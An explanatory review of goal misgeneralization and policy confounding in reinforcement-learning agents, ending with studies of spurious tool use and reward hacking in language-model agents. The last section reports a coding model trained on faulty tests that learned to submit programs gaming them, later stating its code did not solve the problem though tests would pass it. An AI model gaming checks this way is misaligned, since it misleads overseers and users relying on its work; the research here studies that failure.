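Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the true goal or that come up more often. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a 2022 forum post, conjectures that the agent learns the simplest goal that works in training. "Go to the end of the level" should take fewer parameters to encode than "pick up the coin and go to the end". The remaining parameters can take almost any value, so the simple goal occupies a larger part of the space that training searches. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line, which a search is less likely to hit.

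The post applies this to Monster Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues. The agent scores by collecting apples, and shields protect it from five monsters. Training episodes were short, so monsters were present for most of each one. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after all the monsters were gone. The rule "collect shields and apples" is simpler than "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples", and both work in training. The post reports no experiments of its own, and a reader replied that the order in which an agent learns things may matter more than how simple they are.

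Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents to test whether simplicity explains the choice of the yellow gem, and arrived at a different explanation. Simplicity seems plausible because colour is directly available in the pixels, while the agent has to work out shape. They first found a flaw in the original test. The game shrinks its picture before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half of the time but the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore built a cleaner version with small mazes, pure colours and no dead ends.

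They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Most agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several competent ones had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line. A general preference for colour over shape cannot explain this, because the gem was still the yellow object.

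The way the agent receives colour explains this result. Each image arrives as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green. The researchers used a black background in their next experiments, and the objects appear on it as follows.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line or yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
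| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can detect the yellow line through either the red or the green colour channel and earn the same reward. An agent that uses the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem instead. One that uses the red channel can see a red line but not a green one. The apparent preference for yellow could therefore be an arbitrary choice of channel that depends on the random seed.

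To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered their agents a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which is consistent with agents using both channels. An agent's preference for green over red also explained 56 per cent of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over the red line. This is good evidence that the channel matters, but much of the variation remains unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, which suggests that shape may also matter.

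The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Someone who trained a single agent would almost certainly have missed this possibility, or would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the training procedure if they happened to train that one.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents had fairly consistent preferences even among objects they had never been rewarded for reaching. They trained 108 agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some on a single target and others on one target and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first. Nothing in training determined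 these choices, but when the researchers fitted a score for each object to each agent's choices, the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting.

Here shape mattered more than colour, the reverse of the yellow gem result. Brown and Young attribute this to the type of network, since earlier studies had found a similar preference for shape in image classifiers. The two results are compatible if the preference depends on details such as which channels and backgrounds the images use, but it would be unwise to generalise about colour and shape from either one.

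Brown and Young also found that a feature of the first target kept its value after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, that feature became stronger and the second target's new feature gained less. They model an object's value as the sum of its features' weights, and training as raising the target's value to a fixed level.

Suppose that level is 4, all weights start at 0 and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a weight of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red diamond, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. Training splits the missing 2 points equally between its features, so red rises to 3 and diamond to 1. An agent trained on the red diamond alone would have given diamond a weight of 2. In this simplified version, the red cross now has a value of 5 and the red diamond 4, so the agent would prefer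 its old target to its current one.

The full model lets some features count more than others and training on one feature affect another. With 57 shared settings, it predicted the preferences of 298 agents better than the alternatives Brown and Young tried, and a version fitted only to agents with one target predicted the choices of agents with two. This gives some support to the idea that the order of learning matters, but a model that ignored the order did nearly as well. The study used one kind of network, one kind of task and one seed for each training sequence. Given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings on seeds, the model is better evidence about tendencies across many agents than about any single agent.

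### A small average loss

If nobody can reliably predict which goal an agent will learn, the alternative is to train it in situations that reveal wrong goals. This can work, as the 2 per cent result in CoinRun shows, but the arithmetic gives a reason it might not.

Suppose 2 per cent of training levels have the coin away from the end, and an agent that always heads for the end still bumps into the coin in 30 per cent of those. With a reward of 10, it earns 3 on average in the distinguishing levels, where the best policy earns 10, so it loses 7. In all the other levels it loses nothing. Over the whole of training its average loss is

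$$0.02 \times 7 = 0.14,$$

or 1.4 per cent of the reward available. An agent with the right goal that dies in one level out of fifty loses more, at 0.2. A designer who watched the average return would see an almost perfect agent.

The figure of 7 is the agent's regret in the distinguishing levels. For a level $\theta$, regret is the gap between the best expected return and the return of the policy:

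$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training on the levels where this gap is largest. A second program, the adversary, continually searches for levels with high regret for the agent to train on. An agent that ignores the coin will then see more and more levels with the coin out of place. If the adversary raises the share of these levels from 2 per cent to half, the average loss rises from 0.14 to 3.5, which provides a strong training signal to correct the behaviour. The method doesn't require anyone to predict that the agent would learn to head for the end of the level.

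An adversary that selects the levels where the agent scores lowest would choose mazes with no route to the goal, because every policy scores 0 in them, and the agent would learn nothing. Selecting for high regret avoids this because the best possible return in an impossible maze is also 0, so regret is 0. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on the lowest-scoring levels, the agents did not become capable in any levels.

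### What minimax regret guarantees

The training objective is to find the policy whose worst-case regret is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda\, G(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any distribution over the available levels and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret on it. Suppose training finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum. The theorem states that on every distribution of those levels, including the one the agent meets after training, its expected return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

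The proof uses the theorem's assumption that the policy observes everything about the level it is in. Some policy therefore acts optimally in every level and has no regret, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every distribution.

In the CoinRun calculation, suppose that training reduces the worst-case regret to 0.14. The agent then loses at most 0.14 on average even if every level after training has the coin out of place, while the agent that ignores the coin loses 7. Under ordinary training, both agents could lose 0.14 on average, so their returns would be the same. The guarantee does not depend on how rare levels with the coin out of place are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every distribution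 must be one of these approximate minimax-regret policies.

The guarantee depends on the adversary finding the worst levels. If the adversary falls slightly short, the bound weakens by the same amount. The guarantee also covers only the levels the adversary can choose from, so it doesn't cover a change that none of them contains, such as a wall the agent can walk through.

### Minimax regret in practice

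Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds modelled on the earlier games. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner of the maze. In another, it is usually on a dish, and they repeated the dish six times in the agent's input to make it an especially strong cue. The third was a version of Keys and Chests. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and for comparison included runs with no distinguishing levels and runs with only distinguishing levels.

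With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests learned the right goal only when about 10 per cent of the levels distinguished it from the proxy goal. In the dish maze, about 1 per cent was enough. Below these thresholds, the agents did badly in the distinguishing levels but well in the others, and they also did well by the standard of the proxy goal, so they had kept their skills but learned the wrong goal.

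The researchers compared this with two adversaries. The simpler one draws levels from the same source and stores those with the highest estimated regret for reuse. The other also edits stored levels, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, which can turn one useful level into many. In the corner maze, agents trained with either adversary learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, a tenth of the share ordinary training needed. When the editing adversary had exact regret figures, agents learned the right goal in all three environments at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, down to 1 in 100,000.

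Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return in each level. A program could work this out for these small mazes, but nobody can for most tasks, so the researchers also tested an estimate, which was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a level minus its current return. This estimate is too low if the agent has never achieved the best possible return. For example, if an agent could open three chests but has only ever opened one, and still opens one, its estimated regret is 0 while its true regret is 2. In Keys and Chests, where good results in the distinguishing levels rarely happen by chance, the editing adversary did worse with this estimate than ordinary training did.

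The method also has trouble when distinguishing levels never occur in training. In the main experiments, the adversary could make only edits that left the cheese where it was, so without any distinguishing levels to start from, it had none to multiply. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese, the method worked even without such levels at the start, but the researchers had then supplied the missing variety through the editing tool. If designers can't reach any distinguishing level before deployment, they need another remedy. Trinh and colleagues studied one in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert for help, at a penalty.

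The theorem's guarantee also weakens when the agent cannot see the whole level. Suppose the coin is behind one of two identical doors and there is time to open only one. No policy does well in both cases, so some regret is unavoidable. Once the agent's regret in other levels falls below that amount, the objective no longer rewards improvement there, because those levels are not the worst case. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refined objective that might address this.

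Ordinary training looks more effective in CoinRun than in these mazes. Making 2 per cent of the CoinRun levels random was enough for a large improvement, though Langosco and colleagues tested no smaller share above zero, so the smallest share that would work is unknown. The games differ too much for the percentages to be directly comparable. If designers already suspect which cue an agent might learn to follow and can vary it in a tenth of the levels, ordinary training will probably be enough, and it takes about half the computing time of minimax regret. Minimax regret is more useful when the levels that would expose the wrong goal are rare or nobody knows which ones they are.

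Both remedies depend on the reward being correct in unusual levels as well as common ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that it is, but note that designers are likely to misspecify it in unusual cases. An adversary makes such a mistake more harmful, because it may select the levels where the agent does what the designers want but receives a low reward.

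## Habits that depend on the agent's own path

In policy confounding, the agent's regular behaviour creates a correlation between two features, and the agent then relies on one in place of the other. In the brake-light example, by contrast, the correlation came from someone else's driving. Policy confounding can occur without a faulty reward or a planted cue.

Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine along a corridor and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy. The order was ordinary, and the robot could have taken this route in training. Suau and colleagues call the ability to cope with such detours out-of-trajectory generalization. A wet floor or a first request for a glass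 of water is a different problem, because the robot has never encountered either.

### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main experiment uses a small maze with a starting cell on the left and two goals on the right, one green and one purple. The agent sees a green or purple signal in the starting cell. It earns 1 for reaching the goal of that colour and −1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 for each step, so it should take a shortest route. It can always see its own location, but it sees the signal only at the start. Its input includes its last ten observations, and a direct trip takes eight moves, so the signal stays in its input throughout a direct trip.

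Early in training the agent wanders and can arrive near the goals by any route after either signal, so it has to check the signal to choose the correct goal. Later it finds several equally short routes and gradually settles on the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. From then on, it takes the upper path only when the signal is green. A policy that heads for the green goal whenever it is on the upper path then earns the same reward as one that checks the signal, so training no longer favors checking.

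For the test, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slide from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green now ends up on the lower path and goes to the purple goal. The ice is new, but the agent could have taken the same route in the original maze.

To check whether the agents had forgotten the signal, Suau and colleagues gave the network the same ten observations with only the signal's colour swapped, and measured how much the action probabilities changed. Before training, the swap made almost no difference. After 10,000 steps it made a large difference in the top right cell, where the agent chooses its goal, but this effect had weakened by 30,000 steps and disappeared by 100,000. The effect in the starting cell kept growing, and after its first move the fully trained agent relied only on its location.

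### Enough information everywhere, or only on the usual path

Suau and colleagues define a state representation $\Phi$ as a selection of the state's variables. This is a weaker notion than an internal state that stands for something, since it is only a list of what the policy takes into account. In the maze, the full state is the whole history of locations, signals and actions, and a state representation might keep only the first signal and the current location.

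A state representation is Markov if the variables it keeps are enough to determine the reward for each action, and the probabilities of what those variables will be next, in every state. For the reward, this means that

$$\Phi(s) = \Phi(s') \;\Rightarrow\; R(s,a) = R(s',a)$$

for all states $s$ and $s'$ and every action $a$. It is $\pi$-Markov if the same conditions hold for the states that policy $\pi$ visits and the actions it takes there. The table shows the difference at the two goals.

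| Location | Signal at the start | Reward | Occurs under the settled policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green goal | green | +1 | yes |
| Green goal | purple | −1 | no |
| Purple goal | purple | +1 | yes |
| Purple goal | green | −1 | no |

Location does not determine the reward across all four rows, so a Markov representation has to include the signal. Location is enough if we delete the rows that never occur, so after the first move, location alone is $\pi$-Markov for the settled policy. If an agent never leaves its starting cell, even the empty selection is $\pi$-Markov, because nothing ever changes.

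The definition of policy confounding compares seeing the agent somewhere with putting it there. Under the settled policy $\pi$, an agent at the green goal must have seen a green signal, so

$$R^{\pi}(L = \text{green goal}) = +1.$$

Now suppose an experimenter places the agent at the green goal whatever signal it saw. Then

$$R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(L = \text{green goal})) = \pm 1,$$

because the signal may have been either colour. The do-operator, which comes from the theory of causal inference, marks a value that somebody has set from outside. A policy confounds a state representation if, for some state and action, this kind of intervention changes the reward or the transition probabilities that the representation predicts.

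Suau and colleagues prove that whenever a policy lets the agent get by with only some of the variables in a minimal Markov representation, the policy confounds that smaller set. If it did not, predictions made from the smaller set would hold in every state that shares those values, including states the agent never visits. The smaller set would then be Markov, which is impossible if the original was already minimal. The theorem shows that the shortcut exists only because of the policy, but experiments are needed to find out whether a network learns it.

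An agent's policy can also make an otherwise irrelevant variable sufficient for choosing actions. In a maze with a fixed starting cell, no randomness and a visible clock, an agent that always makes the same moves is always in the same place at a given time, so it could choose its actions by the clock alone. An agent that did this would go wrong after a single delay, because the time would no longer match its position.

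### Three gridworlds

Suau and colleagues trained PPO and DQN agents on the Frozen T-Maze and two other gridworlds, with 10 random seeds for each. In Key2Door, the agent must collect a key near the start of a corridor and then open the door at the far end. It observes only its location, so it must remember whether it has the key. On its usual path it always has the key by the third cell, so from there on it no longer needs to remember this. In the test, it starts near the door without the key.

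The third gridworld, Diversion, requires no memory. The agent observes its column and row, but the best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore its row. In the test, a sign forces the agent to the bottom row.

In all three, the PPO agents' test scores first rose with their training scores, then fell as the agents committed to one route. These agents had a rule that worked on the detour and lost it through further training on a correct reward, whereas the CoinRun agents may never have learned to seek the coin. The DQN agents still did well in both the training and test versions long after they had converged.

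DQN's advantage came from its old data. In the Frozen T-Maze, it kept its test performance with a replay buffer of 100,000 steps but lost it with a buffer of 10,000. Buffer size also mattered in the other two gridworlds. It mattered because DQN began with entirely random actions and stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, the small buffer held nothing from the exploratory period, whereas the large one kept all of it until step 100,000. A table with a separate entry for every state would not need to replay old data in this way, because updates on the usual path leave the other entries unchanged.

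### Random actions and where they fail

Continued exploration can supply the missing variety. In the Frozen T-Maze, a DQN agent with the small buffer generalized well if it kept choosing 10 per cent of its actions at random. When the researchers replaced 20 per cent of a PPO agent's actions with random ones, its test performance no longer fell. The added noise also helped in Diversion but not in Key2Door.

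*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures that suggest why the same amount of noise creates many distinguishing situations in the Frozen T-Maze but hardly any in Key2Door. The figures are for a slightly different version of Key2Door, in which the agent can see whether it has the key and can only move left or right. If 20 per cent of its actions were replaced with random ones, an otherwise perfect agent would still take the best action 90 per cent of the time, since half of the random actions are right by luck. With that much noise, an agent beside the door lacks the key in roughly one visit in a thousand or fewer, because it would have to make a long run of mistakes in the same direction to get there without it. In the Frozen T-Maze, one random first move can put the agent on the wrong side.

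Adding more noise to the agent's actions may be dangerous outside a simulator, and it can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that sometimes moves at random should walk further from the edge of a cliff than one that never does.

The way an agent explores can also lead it to learn a spurious rule. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) starts with a cross-shaped gridworld where the agent must move from the end of one arm to the centre. Each of the four training versions has a different starting arm and background colour. If the agent always goes straight to the centre, it sees each colour with only one correct move, so colour perfectly predicts the move. This correlation disappears if the agent also visits the other arms. PPO agents solved all four versions but failed when the background was white.

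DQN judges an action partly by its own estimate of the next state's value, and exploration can leave that estimate inaccurate. An exploring agent often reaches a state and then leaves it by an arbitrary action, so it rarely learns what its own best action there would have earned. In a gridworld of four connected rooms, DQN agents that explored more saw more states, but they estimated values less accurately and did worse in new layouts than agents trained with Explore-Go, the researchers' alternative.

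In Explore-Go, the agent begins each training episode by exploring for a random number of steps, ignoring the reward. It then starts the task from wherever it ends up and learns only from what it does afterwards, so it practises the whole task from unusual places. The method improved performance in new layouts for DQN and PPO, and in a first-person maze built on the video game Doom.

These tests used new layouts and goal positions, so they are only indirect evidence about forced detours. Explore-Go would also need a change before it could help in the Frozen T-Maze. When an agent depends on memory, the method clears that memory after the exploratory phase, which would erase the signal.

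### What the advantage function changes

PPO normally weights its updates by advantage, and Suau argues that this weighting can itself counteract policy confounding. Suppose that the agent's state representation in Key2Door is its location alone. The advantage is then the value of an action in the full state minus the average value at that location:

$$A_\Phi(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(\Phi(s)).$$

Suau shows that this equals

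$$\big(1 - P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))\big)\,\big(Q(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big),$$

where $P(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$ is the share of visits to the location that involve this state and this action, and $\tilde{Q}$ is the average value of all the other combinations at that location. The more common a combination is, the smaller the first factor becomes. The table gives Suau's figures for moving right in the cell next to the door.

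| Probability of the best action | Probability of having the key there | With key: value | With key: advantage | Without key: value | Without key: advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 1 | 0.305 | 0 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 1 | 0.040 | 0 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 1 | 0.006 | 0 | −0.994 |

If the updates use the raw value, moving right with the key keeps a weight of 1 however often the agent does it. Moving right without the key has a weight of 0, so the agent learns nothing directly from making that mistake. If the updates use advantages instead, the familiar success soon has almost no effect, while the update after a rare mistake strongly discourages the agent from repeating it.

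Subtracting $V$ does not change the exact policy gradient, because it lowers every action's value by the same amount and the effects cancel on average, but they may not cancel in a finite batch. Suppose a batch contains ten visits to this cell under the policy in the last row, and the agent has the key and moves right every time. The raw values then give moving right a total weight of 10, while the advantages give it only 0.06. The large update from the raw values also makes moving right more likely without the key, because the network shares its parameters and the batch contains no visits without the key to counteract this. Larger batches should reduce the problem. In Suau's experiments, they helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze.

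The argument holds only if the agent estimates $Q$ at least partly from returns it actually received. A network that estimated $Q$ without taking the key into account would make the same error as the policy.

Normalizing the advantages can also undo the effect. Most PPO programs do this in each batch by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For example, in a batch of nine moves right and one move left, all made with the key and under the same policy, the advantages are 0.006 for each move right and −0.044 for the move left. After normalization they become about 0.33 and −3, so the updates stay large no matter how settled the policy is. Suau suggests that this is why PPO failed in the earlier paper even though it used advantages.

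The experiments support this explanation. Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, in the same three gridworlds with 10 seeds each. Agents trained on unnormalized advantages did well in the test versions, but agents trained on raw values did badly. PPO agents trained on normalized advantages also failed. Swapping the cue showed that the successful agents still responded to the key and the signal late in training.

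In the Frozen T-Maze, the agents trained on raw values settled on one fixed path per signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several. This suggests a simpler explanation for part of the benefit. An agent that keeps varying its route never creates the correlation, and once an agent has stopped visiting a state, no weighting can replace the missing examples. Suau does not claim that the method is guaranteed to produce the right representation, and draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

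### Whether the habit is worth having

One can argue that an agent is right to forget what it does not need. Suau and colleagues accept that such habits can be useful when memory, computing power or data are scarce. On this view, the agent in the maze uses its own position as a record of the signal, much as a reader folds down the corner of a page instead of memorizing the page number.

In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) develop the idea without discussing policy confounding. They call an observation an artifact if it guarantees that the agent made some other observation earlier. They prove that a history containing an artifact can be shortened by at least one observation without losing information about what the agent will observe next. They also trained agents to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid, with and without a path visible on the ground.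 Linear agents needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal without a path, but smaller ones reached it reliably when they could see the shortest path. In another experiment, the agent left a fading trail as it moved. A linear agent with 256 weights per action and a trail did at least as well as a larger agent without one, although the reward did not encourage it to use the trail.

This shows that agents can save memory by using traces of their own behaviour. A trail marks wherever the agent has been, so it would also show if something had pushed the agent aside. In the maze, however, the record is the agent's position. Being on the upper path indicates a green signal only if nothing has moved the agent, and the ice overwrites this record without leaving any sign.

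If something pushes the agent onto the other path in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the agent earns −1 instead of +1 in those episodes, an average loss of $2q$ per episode. At one episode in a hundred, the average loss is 0.02, and forgetting the signal would be sensible if the burden of remembering it outweighed that loss, as it may in a small robot. This efficiency argument does not justify the habit in these experiments. The agents had enough memory, and the signal was in their input throughout a direct trip, so they gained no reward and saved no storage by ignoring it.

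### Larger environments

Suau and colleagues designed their gridworlds to expose the problem, and they leave open how common it is in realistic settings. Studies of larger tasks show that agents often fail when they are off their usual path, but these studies usually don't identify the cue behind the failure.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) report the largest failures in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They tested whether trained agents could take over simulated robots from other trained agents in mid-run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot fell in 3.9 per cent of ordinary runs, but in 81.6 per cent of runs they took over from other PPO agents. Each agent had its own way of holding the upper body for balance, and could not recover from another's posture. Agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm with a replay buffer, failed in 38 per cent of the runs they took over from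 other SAC agents, so replay does not reliably prevent these failures at this scale. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, failure rates were 10 per cent or less.

Lan and colleagues then started some training episodes from states in the agent's own earlier runs, favouring those where it now expected a low return. This cut the failure rate from 38 to 5.8 per cent when one SAC agent took over the humanoid from another, with no loss in ordinary performance. Suau and colleagues count the original failures as a simple form of policy confounding. They may be, but the agents could also just lack the skill to recover from unfamiliar postures, and nobody changed a single cue to test which explanation is right.

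The same doubt applies to a result in *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023). MuZero plans with a learned model of its environment, and this model became less accurate as the policy being evaluated moved further from the one that had collected the data. Suau cites this as evidence of policy confounding, but any model trained on narrow data might lose accuracy in the same way.

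*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) comes closer to identifying the cue. In the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, importance maps suggested that an agent was attending to the on-screen timer and background clouds, both of which change as the character advances. Such maps can mislead, as they did in Pong, so the researchers also trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard and timer. It reached the same training reward. This shows that the timer was enough to play by, as in the maze with the clock, but not that the agent with the full screen depended on it. To settle the question, researchers would need to apply both parts of the gridworld method in one large environment. They would force a competent agent onto a route it could have taken in training, then swap the suspected cue to see whether the agent's choice changes.

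## Spurious rules in language-model agents

A language model searches the web or runs programs by generating strings of tokens that call a tool, and the tool's output is added to the text the model reads. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not constrain why the model calls a tool. In two studies from 2026, models earned reward for the wrong reason. One learned to search the web whenever an irrelevant tag appeared, and the other learned to write programs that passed a faulty set of tests, even though it could describe those programs as wrong.

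### A tag that sets off a web search

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematical ones. The model could call a web search, which helps with facts, or a Python interpreter, which helps with calculation. The researchers used GRPO with eight responses per question and gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

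Each run added one cue to every question of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three of the cues suggested searching: a line naming a web index as the question's source, the tag REFERENCE, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that look things up. The other three suggested programming: a notebook-cell header, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag CODE. None of the cues carried information about whether a question needed a tool.

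If the cue appears with every factual question and no others during training, "search when the question needs a fact" and "search when the cue is there" lead to the same searches. The two rules differ on a mathematical question with the cue, so the researchers gave the trained model each mathematical test question twice, once with the cue and once without, and compared how often it searched. The difference measures the model's reliance on the cue. Some test questions came from DeepMath, the source of the mathematical training questions, and others from GSM8K, a collection of school problems that the researchers kept out of training. All figures in the table are percentages.

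| Cue during training | Test questions | Searches, with / without cue | Correct answers, with / without cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | DeepMath | 22.6 / 2.7 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Web index | GSM8K | 40.1 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Answer tags | DeepMath | 23.4 / 1.7 | 48.8 / 57.4 |
| Answer tags | GSM8K | 9.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
| REFERENCE | DeepMath | 9.5 / 1.8 | 56.4 / 57.8 |
| REFERENCE | GSM8K | 21.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 / 89.2 |

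The largest rise in the search rate was 39.2 percentage points. The same cues changed the rate by at most 0.4 points before training, and by at most 1.8 points after training on the same questions without cues. The habit therefore came from pairing the cues with factual questions, not from the cues' wording alone or from learning to search.

### Why correct answers hide the fault

With the web-index cue, the model searched on 40 per cent of the GSM8K questions instead of 1 per cent, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.4 points. A model can make a pointless search, ignore the result and still do the sum correctly. Yang and colleagues write the expected reward for a question $x$ as

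$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\,P(R=1 \mid x, T),$$

where $T$ is the choice of tool. Suppose a model solves a problem 84 per cent of the time whether or not it searches. Its expected reward is then 0.84 if it never searches and 0.84 if it always does, so neither the training reward nor an accuracy score distinguishes the two policies.

This fault is harder to train away than the one in CoinRun, where an agent that ran past the coin lost the reward. An agent should also act differently when a mathematical question has a misleading tag, but the wrong action may earn it just as much reward.

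The researchers used the answer-tag cue to test how many exceptions were needed to remove its effect. When 80 per cent of the questions with the cue were factual and the rest mathematical, the cue still raised searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points, down from 21.7 with a perfect correlation. At 70 per cent the effect was gone, and at 60 and 50 per cent it was about 2 points or less. In CoinRun, exceptions in just 2 per cent of levels made a large difference. The language model may have needed so many more because it was not penalised for needless searches, but the researchers ran each percentage only once, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

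Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 11.8 points with the answer-tag cue. The cue led to searches on only 9.5 per cent of those questions, so the searches could explain at most 9.5 points of the drop. The cue may also have affected the model's answers in another way, or the small excess may be chance.

### Competence or meaning

The programming cues had much less effect. After Yang and colleagues trained models with these cues on the mathematical questions, they counted needless Python calls on factual questions from the training source. The notebook header lowered the rate of such calls by 0.3 points, and the tag CODE raised it by 0.7. The script line raised it by 5.2 points, but the line's effect was already 3.4 points before any training.

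Their explanation is that a model associates a cue with a tool only if it has learned to use that tool well. Over the 30 steps of training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to about 75 per cent, while accuracy on mathematical questions stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

The programming cues might also have been weaker. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers swapped the cues, attaching programming cues to factual questions and search cues to mathematical ones. The table gives the range of effects, in percentage points, over three cues and two test sets.

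| | Cue on factual questions (model learned to search) | Cue on mathematical questions (model made little progress) |
|---|---|---|
| Search cue | 7.7 to 39.2 more searches | −1.2 to 2.2 more Python calls |
| Programming cue | 0.0 to 3.5 more searches | −0.3 to 5.2 more Python calls |

Only one of the four combinations produced a large effect. In the left-hand column, the model learned the factual task with either kind of cue but formed a strong shortcut only with search cues, which is good evidence that the cue's meaning matters. Pretraining texts probably often associate a word like "reference" with looking something up, so later training could strengthen an existing association.

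The evidence for the role of competence is weaker. The two columns differ in the tool, the questions and the test, as well as in how well the model had learned. Flat accuracy on the mathematical questions also suggests that calling Python brought little extra reward. If so, training would have reinforced Python calls only weakly, with or without a cue, and a model already expert with Python might have given the same result. The experiment did not include a model that learned to use Python well during training while seeing a programming cue.

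Each result also comes from a single training run of one model. Ramanauskas and Şimşek needed hundreds of agents to discover that the random seed could determine which colour channel an agent relied on. Competence is a plausible explanation that fits every result so far, but nobody has varied competence while holding everything else fixed.

### A penalty for needless calls

To remove the shortcut, Yang and colleagues changed the reward. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question and each tool call, and judged whether a competent model could have answered without that tool. Each unnecessary call cost 0.5:

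$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} - 0.5 \times (\text{number of unnecessary calls}).$$

A correct answer now gets a reward of 0.5 instead of 1 if the model made one needless search, and 0 if it made two. Even when all eight responses are correct, GRPO can discourage needless searches because responses that include them can score below the group's average.

The penalty reduced needless searches to 0.3 per cent or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy on GSM8K with the cue was about 92 per cent. These figures are for mathematical questions, on which a model that never searched would appear ideal, so they do not show whether the penalised models still searched when a factual question required it. The judge is also a proxy for what designers want. For example, its instructions class double-checking as unnecessary, but some designers would want the model to double-check.

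### A coding model and its faulty tests

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming problems with a reward they knew to be faulty. The reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test program with three known weaknesses, each of which could let a submission pass without solving the problem. They gave the model each problem but not the tests or a list of the weaknesses. They measured whether the programs worked with a complete set of tests that played no part in this training.

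The pass rate on the faulty tests rose to 0.86, while the true pass rate peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the faulty tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones. By the end, about 65 per cent of submissions were hacks. For a period between the peak and the end, more programs passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete ones.

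The study's main interest is in what the model could say about such programs. At each checkpoint, the researchers showed it a fixed set of programs, without any test results, and asked about three things:

- whether the program solved the task (correctness self-assessment)
- whether a limited set of tests would accept it (proxy recognition)
- how, if at all, it could pass such tests while failing the task (exploit reasoning)

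Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5, and human annotators agreed with the scores on 92 per cent of the examples they checked. Self-assessment reached the researchers' threshold at about step 27, proxy recognition at step 47 and exploit reasoning at step 103. Sustained hacking, meaning a hack rate of at least 25 per cent at two checkpoints in a row, began at about step 164.

The scoring guide for self-assessment gives high marks for a clear, well-argued verdict, and the scorers did not know whether the verdict was right. A model could therefore score well by confidently calling a hack correct, so the scores do not establish that the model knew by step 27 that its hacks were wrong. Another count by Beigi and colleagues is more informative because it records the conclusions the model reached in its reasoning about a fixed set of hacks.

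| Training step | Treated the hack as correct | Acknowledged that it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 11% |
| 80 | 53% | 34% |
| 200 | 14% | 74% |

In the remaining cases the model was uncertain. In one example of the same progression, the model first solved a problem honestly, then submitted a hack that it believed was a solution, and by step 140 wrote that its program was "not solving the problem" but that the tests would accept it.

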